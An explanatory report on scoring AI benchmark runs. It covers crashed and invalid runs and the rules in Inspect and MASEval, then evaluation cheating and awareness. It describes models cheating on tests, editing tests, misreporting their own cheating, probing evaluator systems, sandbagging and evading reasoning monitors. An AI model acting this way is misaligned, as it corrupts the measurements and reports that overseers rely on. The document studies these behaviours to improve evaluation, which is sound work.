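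For a model with a true success rate *p*, when a share *c* of failing attempts crash, the reported rate is

p/(1 − c(1 − p))

With *c* at 40 per cent, a model that succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts would gain less than four points, scoring 93.8, while one that succeeds on 50 per cent would gain 12.5 points. The bias therefore changes the gap between models as well as their scores.

Retries work well, and better than exclusion, when a crash depends on the task but not on how the attempt was going. In the example with easy and hard tasks, repeating the 20 crashed runs would restore the original mix of tasks, and the model would score 60 per cent on average.

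The Inspect framework leaves retries off by default, and its maker, the UK AI Security Institute, warns that they can shift the results. If a bug in an agent appears only with certain kinds of input, those inputs get more attempts, which may raise their chance of success. Evaluators should check afterwards that retried runs don't have significantly different results from the rest.

That check can miss the bias worked out above. If all tasks are equally hard, the pass rate is 62.5 per cent both for runs that finish on the first attempt and for runs that needed a retry. The two rates match, but both are 12.5 points too high. The evaluator also has to read the discarded attempts to see whether the model was already failing when they crashed. Inspect keeps the original errors in a separate field of the log, so the evaluator can at least see where to look.

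Retrying can also replace a valid answer. If the connection to a grader model breaks and any retries of the request also fail, Inspect treats the whole run as an error. If retries of the run are turned on, it may then generate a new answer with the tested model. Grading the saved answer again is safer, particularly if the grader tends to fail on long, confused answers that are probably wrong.

### Strict accuracy and accuracy among valid answers

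A run can also fail to produce a usable answer without crashing. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, a text expresses. Each of 21 models read 1,000 short Russian texts and ranked the three values that best fitted each one. The models had to return a single JSON object (text in a format that software can read) with the exact names of the values. The researchers counted an empty reply, a refusal or a reply without a permitted first choice as an output failure.

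The main measure was strict accuracy, which counts every output failure as a wrong answer:

strict accuracy = right answers/all items

accuracy among valid answers = right answers/valid answers

Strict accuracy is therefore the accuracy among valid answers multiplied by the share of outputs that are valid. Pooled across 20 of the models, strict accuracy was 68.3 per cent of 20,000 outputs, and another 6,153 outputs were valid but wrong. That leaves about 187 output failures, or 0.9 per cent, and implies an accuracy among valid answers of about 68.9 per cent. With so few failures, it hardly matters which measure a reader uses.

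Counting invalid answers as wrong matters a great deal for the remaining model, Phi-3-Medium, which gave a valid answer to only 57.7 per cent of the items. Its strict accuracy could not have exceeded 57.7 per cent, even if every valid answer had been right. If its valid answers were as accurate as those of the other models, its strict accuracy would be about 40 per cent. A developer whose software needs JSON would want the strict figure, but that figure mixes the ability to recognise values with the separate skill of following a format.

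Chetvergov and colleagues kept Phi-3-Medium in the comparison of strict accuracy but left it out of their analysis of which values models confuse, because fewer than 80 per cent of its answers were valid. This is sensible because the texts on which a model gives valid answers may be unusually easy. The next-lowest model had 94.8 per cent valid answers, so a cut-off of 90 per cent would have excluded the same model. Anyone who drops whole models should report a check like this, because a cut-off chosen after seeing the results can remove a model whose results are inconvenient.

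The study also uses a third denominator, the 6,153 errors in which the first choice was valid but wrong. The right value was in second or third place in 67.7 per cent of these errors. Across all outputs, the right value was among the top three 89.2 per cent of the time.

### How Inspect counts a run

Evaluation software applies a rule for missing runs whether or not the evaluator has thought about one. The UK AI Security Institute's scoring policy for Inspect distinguishes three outcomes:

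| Outcome | When it occurs | In the denominator? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | The grader judges the model's response | Yes |
| Error | A connection, sandbox or piece of code breaks, or the item has no usable reference answer | No, unless the evaluator chooses to score errored runs |
| Unscored | The grader finishes without reaching a verdict | No |

In the policy's four-item example, the model gets one item right and one wrong, and the other two are lost to a scoring error and an unreadable verdict. The accuracy is 1/2 because the lost items are left out. Counting both as wrong gives a lower bound of 1/4, and counting both as right gives an upper bound of 3/4. The evaluator can also tell Inspect to score a run on whatever the model had done before an error. With that setting, if the item with the scoring error had instead crashed while the model was working, and the grader had marked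 the partial work wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3.

Inspect treats unreadable output differently depending on which model produced it. If the tested model omits the answer line the prompt asked for, graders that look for that line mark the answer incorrect and record an invalid format as the reason. If a grader model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the run unscored. The rationale is that the tested model is expected to follow instructions, whereas the grader is part of the measuring instrument.

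This default is reasonable if the evaluator has made the format clear and written an extraction rule that matches it. Even then, it is sometimes unclear whether the model or the grader caused a failure. A rambling answer may confuse the grader, so that the model's own output removes the run from the denominator. Inspect's mathematics grader has the opposite problem. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation on scorers, the grader marks an answer incorrect, without recording a reason, if comparing it with the reference takes too long. A correct answer in an awkward form could therefore lose a mark because of the grader's time limit.

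Inspect's summary can hide missing scores. If a model attempts an item twice, and one run is correct and the other unscored, the default average is 1.0 and the summary counts one scored item and no unscored ones. The unscored count also leaves out cases where the grader returns nothing. The log keeps the result of each run, so evaluators should calculate coverage from those records.

The default averaging also counts both a wrong answer and no answer as zero, so an evaluator who wants to report refusals separately has to keep the original labels.

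Inspect's option to treat refusals as errors can raise a score. A model that passes 40 of 100 runs, fails 40 and refuses 20 scores 40 per cent if refusals earn no marks, and 50 per cent if they are errors and the evaluation continues without them. According to its documentation, Inspect identifies a refusal by a content-filter signal that accompanies the response. A refusal written in ordinary prose may not trigger that signal, so two models that refuse equally often can be scored over different numbers of runs.

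The evaluator can also decide how many errors to tolerate. Inspect stops the evaluation at the first error by default, but a setting of 0.1 lets it continue until more than 10 per cent of runs have errors, and a setting of 5 allows five errors. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that evaluators might tolerate some errors during development but none in the final test. If 10 per cent of runs have errors, the upper and lower bounds on the score can be ten points apart, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The strict default avoids scores with missing results, but it may also lead evaluators to retry failed runs, which can hide the missing results without removing the bias.

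Evaluators must also decide how to record runs that hang. If the evaluation process ends before every run finishes, Inspect can recover the log, and by default it marks the unfinished runs for another attempt. The evaluator can have Inspect permanently record runs as errors if they hang every time. The log's status then becomes "success" if every planned run has a final result, even though some runs have no verdict. The evaluator can limit how many unfinished runs Inspect closes this way, so that a provider's outage doesn't pass as a complete evaluation.

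### How MASEval draws the line

MASEval, a software library for benchmarking AI agents, puts more emphasis on what caused a failure. MASEval's *Exception Handling* separates agent errors from environment errors at the point where a tool checks its input. If an agent sends text where the tool needs a number, the check fails and the failure counts as an agent error. If the input passes the check and the database then breaks, the failure counts as an environment error. The recommended score includes agent errors and excludes everything the library classes as a benchmarking failure, such as faults in the software that simulates a user.

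In the documentation's sample output, 60 of 100 tasks succeed and 92 count towards the score, so the success rate is 60/92, or 65.2 per cent. The bounds are 60 per cent, if the 8 excluded tasks are all counted as failures, and 68 per cent, if they are all counted as successes.

The boundary is easy for software to apply, but it can excuse an agent for errors it caused. One of the library's examples is a database query that times out after passing the input check. The database may have been overloaded, or the agent may have requested far too much data. The run is dropped from the denominator in both cases, even though the agent's mistake caused the timeout in the second.

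MASEval also excludes tasks that exceed their deadline. This is appropriate when slow servers cause the delay. But if the agent runs out of time because it keeps repeating a useless step, excluding the run spares it the penalty it would get for a wrong answer.

The documentation shows how to rerun tasks that failed because of the environment, the simulated user, or an error that can't be classified, and how to merge the results. The example code removes the original failures from the merged list, so an evaluator also needs to keep the first set of results to know how many tasks needed a second attempt.

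### One set of logs, five scores

A framework's default settings can affect a published score as much as a real difference between models. A hypothetical evaluation of 100 runs might produce 50 passes, 20 wrong answers, 4 answers in the wrong format, 6 refusals, 10 time-outs, 5 sandbox crashes and 5 unreadable verdicts from the grader.

| Runs that the evaluator excludes | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
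| None | 50/100 | 50.0% |
| Sandbox crashes and unreadable verdicts | 50/90 | 55.6% |
| Those and time-outs | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Those and refusals | 50/74 | 67.6% |
| Those and answers in the wrong format | 50/70 | 71.4% |

None of these calculations contains a mistake. Inspect excludes unreadable verdicts by default, excludes crashes if the evaluation continues past them, and has an option to exclude refusals. MASEval excludes time-outs. The last row is the accuracy among valid answers. If one laboratory publishes 56 per cent and another publishes 71, readers will probably attribute the difference to the models or the prompts, but it may come from which runs each laboratory's configuration file excludes.

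The right row depends on the claim. The first row fits a claim about the share of jobs that a customer gets done under these conditions. The last could fit a claim about the model's knowledge, provided the lost runs resemble the others. Excluding time-outs is hard to defend if the claim is about working within a deadline. Accepting the defaults is also a choice of row, so an evaluator who does so should be able to explain why that row fits the claim.

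For some claims, no row in the table is good enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of security exercises, one model didn't engage with the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. Counting those attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, and excluding them assumes that it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. For a claim about capability, counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives bounds at least 30 percentage points apart, so the evaluator has to reduce the refusals and test again.

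### What official guidance asks for

CAISI published its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its next draft on evaluation, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and covers a different kind of test.

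The AI 800-2 draft is voluntary guidance. Its practices, which Princeton University's comment discusses one by one, include debugging the evaluation, considering results for each item alongside the totals, and limiting claims to what the results support. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With item-level results and transcripts, an outsider could recalculate a score under a different rule for failed and invalid runs.

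The comment doesn't mention a rule for which runs to count in the denominator. It quotes two sources of variation from the draft's advice on statistics: the randomness of the model's output and the choice of items. Lost runs are a third source of uncertainty, which an error bar based only on those two doesn't include.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026) recommends that evaluators sort failures into categories and track them across runs. When they find a problem, they should document it, decide whether to repeat the affected part of the evaluation, and record what they did. It also recommends labelling logs as debugging, development or final runs, which makes it harder to pass off a lucky trial run as the final result.

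The document doesn't say how much to repeat, and this can change the score. In the earlier example, the model had 50 passes, 30 failures and 20 crashes. Suppose a memory limit caused the crashes, all in runs that would otherwise have failed, and the evaluator raises the limit so that nothing crashes. The model's true success rate is 50 per cent, so repeating only the 20 crashed runs adds about 10 passes and brings the score to about 60 per cent. Repeating all 100 runs gives about 50 per cent. The affected part is therefore every run made under the faulty conditions, for every model in the comparison.

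The document doesn't cover interpreting results or testing agents, though many of its practices apply to agent tests. This leaves a gap, because agents' runs are long and use many tools, so more can break. The glossary recommends preregistration, in which researchers agree on their objectives and methods before collecting data. Such a plan could include a rule for invalid runs.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity here means roughly that the result reflects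 the model and not a fault in the test.

These requirements are general, and developers could try to meet them with any of the rules above, but they are still relevant to lost runs. A score that rises when more sandboxes crash is poor evidence about the model, so it is hard to call it internally valid. Another team also can't reproduce B's 68.8 per cent unless the report states that the denominator was 80.

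### A model disclosure

An evaluator can put everything that readers need into a short table and a few sentences. For models A and B, the table might be:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned runs | 100 | 100 |
| Passed | 60 | 55 |
| Failed, including refusals and wrong formats | 40 | 25 |
| Sandbox never started | 0 | 12 |
| Sandbox crashed during the run | 0 | 5 |
| Grader's verdict unreadable | 0 | 3 |
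| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Repeated runs | 0 | 0 |
| Main score, invalid runs excluded | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| Score with invalid runs as failures | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Bounds | 60.0% | 55.0% to 75.0% |

The text beside it would state the rule and when the evaluator fixed it. It could read, "Before the first run, we decided to exclude runs that ended because of the sandbox or the grader, to count refusals and wrong formats as failures, and not to repeat any runs. We also decided not to name a leader if one model's score fell inside the other's bounds." Without a rule fixed in advance, an evaluator who prefers one model can try several denominators and publish the one that most favors that model. If the rule turns out to be bad, the evaluator can still change it, as long as the report gives the results under both rules.

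Lost runs need a separate column for each model, because an overall coverage of 90 per cent would not show that all 20 lost runs were B's. Hung's study of AI preferences had uneven losses of this kind.

Readers can narrow the bounds themselves if they know why runs were lost. Twelve of B's runs ended before the model had done anything. If the start-up faults affected easy and hard tasks equally, a reader can exclude those 12 and apply the bounds only to the other eight. B's score then lies between 55/88 and 63/88 (62.5 to 71.6 per cent), which is above A's 60 per cent however the eight would have ended. At the lower end, B's lead is only 2.5 points, far less than the sampling error on 100 runs, so B may still not be the better model. Grading the three saved answers again would narrow the range further without any new runs.

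## What happens to the score when a model cheats or recognises the test?

Unlike a crashed run, which usually has no verdict, a run in which the model cheats successfully is scored as a pass, even though it doesn't show the ability that the evaluator set out to measure. In an overview that CAISI published in late 2025, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between the task's purpose and its implementation. They describe two types. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on the internet. In grader gaming, it meets the scoring software's criteria without doing the task.

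Successful cheating doesn't show that the model lacks the ability either. Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro suggested that a model that looks up a published fix may well be able to write one itself. An evaluator can't tell from the original run alone whether an honest attempt would have succeeded.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, on its suite of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. In some runs the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR then estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half of the time) under three rules:

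| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes within the rules? |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long are the tasks it can do, judging only by runs without cheating? |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long are the tasks on which it gets a pass by any route? |

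METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This suits a customer who would reject work done by forbidden means. The resulting score probably understates the model's ability, because it treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated.

Discarding runs in which the model cheated overstates its honest ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the score then leaves out runs it would probably have failed.

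Counting runs that used these shortcuts as successes may mislead even someone who cares only about results. The shortcuts worked because the test environment contained hidden tests and stored answers, which real work rarely includes.

Counting cheating as failure and then as success would give lower and upper bounds on the model's success rate without cheating. But failures on short tasks can lengthen an estimated time horizon, so the estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours aren't strict bounds.

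Discarding the runs produces such a wide interval because it left METR with no data for several long tasks. Suppose a model honestly passes nearly every task of up to four hours and cheats on every 16-hour task. If the cheating counts as failure, the horizon lies somewhere between 4 and 16 hours. If the evaluator discards those runs, the longest remaining tasks are four hours long and the model passes almost all of them. The evaluator can then tell that the horizon is longer than four hours, but can hardly tell how much longer. Counting the runs as successes causes the same problem, because the model then fails no long tasks.

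Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With so few long tasks, an estimate of 270 hours depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The wide interval around 11.3 hours can't be the only reason, because METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also changes more than twentyfold depending on how METR treats cheating runs. It depends on detection too, because a cheating run that METR missed counts as an honest success under all three rules.

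METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post because METR had used confidential information. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

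### How often agents cheat

CAISI looked for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. It built a search tool from several language models and at first made them flag too much, including every internet search and every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged runs and refined the criteria. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the tool became more reliable once the reviewing models had the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what not to flag. People also checked every successful case before CAISI counted it.

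| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs passed this way | Cases by model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Found answers to security exercises online | 0.3% | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a general repair | 0.2% | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target without using the specified flaw | 4.8% | Five models, often on the same tasks |

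These shares are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. They also pool several models. In that comparison, o4-mini cheated successfully in five of its 498 runs, about 1 per cent, while the other four models had no such cases. A pooled rate of 0.2 per cent would be a poor guide to whether cheating affected o4-mini's score.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. CAISI examined 14 models for guessing on Cybench and found that all of them had tried to guess the answer to at least one exercise from its description. Some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but the scoring software restores the originals before grading. Failed attempts to cheat don't inflate the score, but they show which safeguards it depends on.

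All the models CAISI tested date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, UK AISI used a language model to look for attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests. All the models tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with those in CAISI's table, which includes only successful cheating.

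AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but CAISI cites a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. That study used versions of benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. AISI's sample of five models was also too small to reveal anything but a strong trend.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. An evaluator therefore has to examine the model's actions, and AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results, though no evaluator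 can rule out cheating that went undetected.

### When nobody forbade the shortcut

Under CAISI's definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. If the prompt doesn't mention the internet and the model looks up the answer, the run still isn't evidence that the model could have worked the answer out. Whether the score is valid for that purpose depends on what the evaluator intended.

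Using an internet connection that the evaluator supplied does not by itself show that a model breaks rules. The model may be like a student who consults a book during an exam that nobody said was closed-book, and who therefore has not disobeyed anyone. The fault may lie with the task.

CAISI found faults of this kind in its own prompts. The Cybench prompt didn't forbid models to look up solutions. The CVE-Bench prompt didn't require models to use the specified security flaw. It also restricted outside information so broadly that models couldn't download the target's source code, which human researchers often do. The new CVE-Bench prompt allows models to inspect the source code, forbids them to look up analyses of the flaw, and warns that causing the required effect by another route counts as failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's search tool.

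Vague rules also distort comparisons. Two models may be equally good at finding security flaws, but if one avoids the internet out of caution and the other looks up the answers, the cautious one scores lower. The benchmark then partly measures how each model interprets an ambiguous rule.

Clearer instructions would probably prevent some cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly to reading users' instructions too permissively. Models tested by AISI often admitted what they had done but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. But unclear instructions can't explain every case, because AISI also saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

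Before the evaluation, an evaluator could ask a few people who know the field whether the instructions permit a particular shortcut. If their answers differ, the evaluator should rewrite the instructions before penalising any model for taking the shortcut.

A faulty task can still provide evidence of a model's propensities. AISI once misconfigured a security exercise, making it impossible for any model to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The run was invalid as a test of capability, but it is evidence of what the model may do when it can't make progress. Because the task was impossible, the run is a poor basis for estimating how often the model would do this in ordinary work.

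### Behaving differently in a test

A model that follows every rule can still produce a misleading score if it recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It threatens external validity because the results may not carry over to ordinary use, even if the grader judges every run correctly. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully, so that a test of propensity makes it look safer than it is. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so that a test of capability underestimates what it can do.

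Some awareness is visible in the transcript, as when a model writes that a scenario looks artificial. Removing those transcripts doesn't solve the problem if the model often recognises tests without writing so. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10 per cent of runs that it treats as real and 2 per cent of runs that it recognises as tests. In 100 runs it recognises the test 75 times but mentions this only 25 times:

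| Runs | Number | Expected harmful actions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised and mentioned | 25 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Recognised but not mentioned | 50 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Not recognised | 25 | 2.5 | 10% |
| All runs | 100 | 4.0 | 4% |
| All except those that mention a test | 75 | 3.5 | 4.7% |

Dropping the 25 runs raises the estimate only from 4 to 4.7 per cent, which is still less than half the rate in runs the model treats as real.

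### Measuring stated and unstated awareness

One way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Berglund and colleagues in which frontier models answered well above chance. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not have considered the question while doing the task.

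Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, instead compared what models write with their activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing text. They used six models with openly available weights and between 7 and 49 billion parameters. To find a pattern associated with tests, they took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two activations gives a direction:

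v = (1/16) × Σ (activation for real user − activation for evaluator)

The probe score of any other prompt is the component of its activation along *v*. A low score means the activation is closer to the evaluator side.

They tested this probe on 100 prompts from real conversations and 100 from MASK, a test of honesty, repeating the comparison with ten different samples. At the best layer of every model, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.7. This area is the probability that the probe scores a random conversation prompt higher than a random MASK prompt, so 0.5 is chance.

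In the test of stated awareness, each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). Depending on the model, 93.9 to 99.8 per cent of responses scored 0. In the larger Olmo 3 model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9 per cent before fine-tuning to 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning version.

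The internal and written measures hardly agreed on individual prompts. Their rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

Tied scores could also explain the low correlation. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, only 5.3 per cent of responses scored above 0. With so many ties, the correlation could reach only about 0.39 even if the probe ranked all of those responses above the rest. The probe may also be detecting subject or style, because MASK questions differ from ordinary chats in both as well as in being a test. A better check would use prompts that match in subject and style and differ only in the cues to a test.

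### What would show that awareness changed the behaviour?

Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes what the model does. To show that it does, researchers have to change the model's recognition of the test while keeping the task the same, then measure the behaviour that the test is about. Heidari and colleagues did the first part by steering four models, which means adding the probe's direction to their activations. This raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. But the awareness score measures what the models wrote about being tested, not how honest their answers were.

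*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes two studies of how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed reasoning about being tested and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering shifted safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. An evaluator therefore can't correct every model's score by the same amount or assume that awareness always makes models look safer.

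These interventions need controls, because inserting "this is a test" into a model's reasoning may act as an instruction to be careful, and strong steering can damage the model's output in general. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. A useful control is to insert text of the same length on another subject, or to steer equally strongly in a random direction. If the control changes the behaviour just as much, awareness of the test isn't the explanation.

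Correlations are weaker evidence. According to the same paper, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention tests more often also tend to behave more safely. But the training that made them safer may also have made them mention tests more often.

A case from November 2026 shows how hard it is to detect sandbagging from scores alone. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi suspects sandbagging. That is possible, but one outside group found large improvements in biology and another found both gains and losses, so the tests may have measured different skills. Lower scores on tests that the model recognises, with no drop on matched tests that it doesn't, would be much stronger evidence of sandbagging.

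Evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This method works only if the reasoning reveals the model's strategy. OpenAI reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor.

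Another approach is to make the test more like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next response. These prompts contain fewer artificial cues than scenarios invented by experts. The method is less suited to rare situations, which may not appear in the sample.

### Repair the test, report several estimates or withhold the number

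Repairing the test and running it again is the only option that produces new evidence of what the model can do without cheating. It works best when a few loopholes cause most of the cheating, as on CVE-Bench, where several models cheated on the same tasks. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its security tests to software installation and approved websites. It also suggests removing files that leak answers and adding checks that are hidden from the model.

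The repairs add time to evaluations, and METR's already take at least one to two weeks. Cutting off the internet also prevents legitimate uses such as reading documentation. As with crashed runs, the evaluator has to repeat all runs on the repaired tasks, not only the affected ones. They also have to rerun earlier models if anyone wants to compare them.

Adding a rule to the prompt is easier, but it can make the test easier to recognise. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt warned the model that it was being monitored and could "fail the interview". That risk may be acceptable in a capability test if the warning reduces cheating, but in a propensity test the warning could change the behaviour under study.

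Reporting several estimates needs no new runs and shows readers how much the result depends on how cheating is treated. If successful cheating is rare, the estimates of a plain success rate will be close together, and the choice of treatment may not matter. When the estimates are as far apart as 11 and 270 hours, they can support few decisions, and people can quote whichever number suits their case. Reporting several estimates also helps little when a model recognises the test without saying so, because the evaluator doesn't know which runs to reclassify.

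CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Discarding a handful of runs has little effect on the score. When comparing models, however, the evaluator should apply the same rule to all of them. If model A's rare cheating runs are discarded while model B's frequent ones are marked as failures, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in rules.

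The case for withholding the score is that people will use it whatever warnings come with it. METR adds a model to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, only when it has an estimate it is confident in, and it had not added GPT-5.6 Sol by August 2026. An outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of another model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested, according to Heidari and colleagues, who cite a 2026 report by Anthropic.

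Withholding a score may also let a developer whose model cheats a lot escape an unfavourable result, and a chart that leaves out such models can distort the trend. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It left GPT-5.6 Sol off the chart but published all three estimates in a separate post and explained why it did not trust them. This gave readers the evidence of cheating without adding a doubtful point to the trend.
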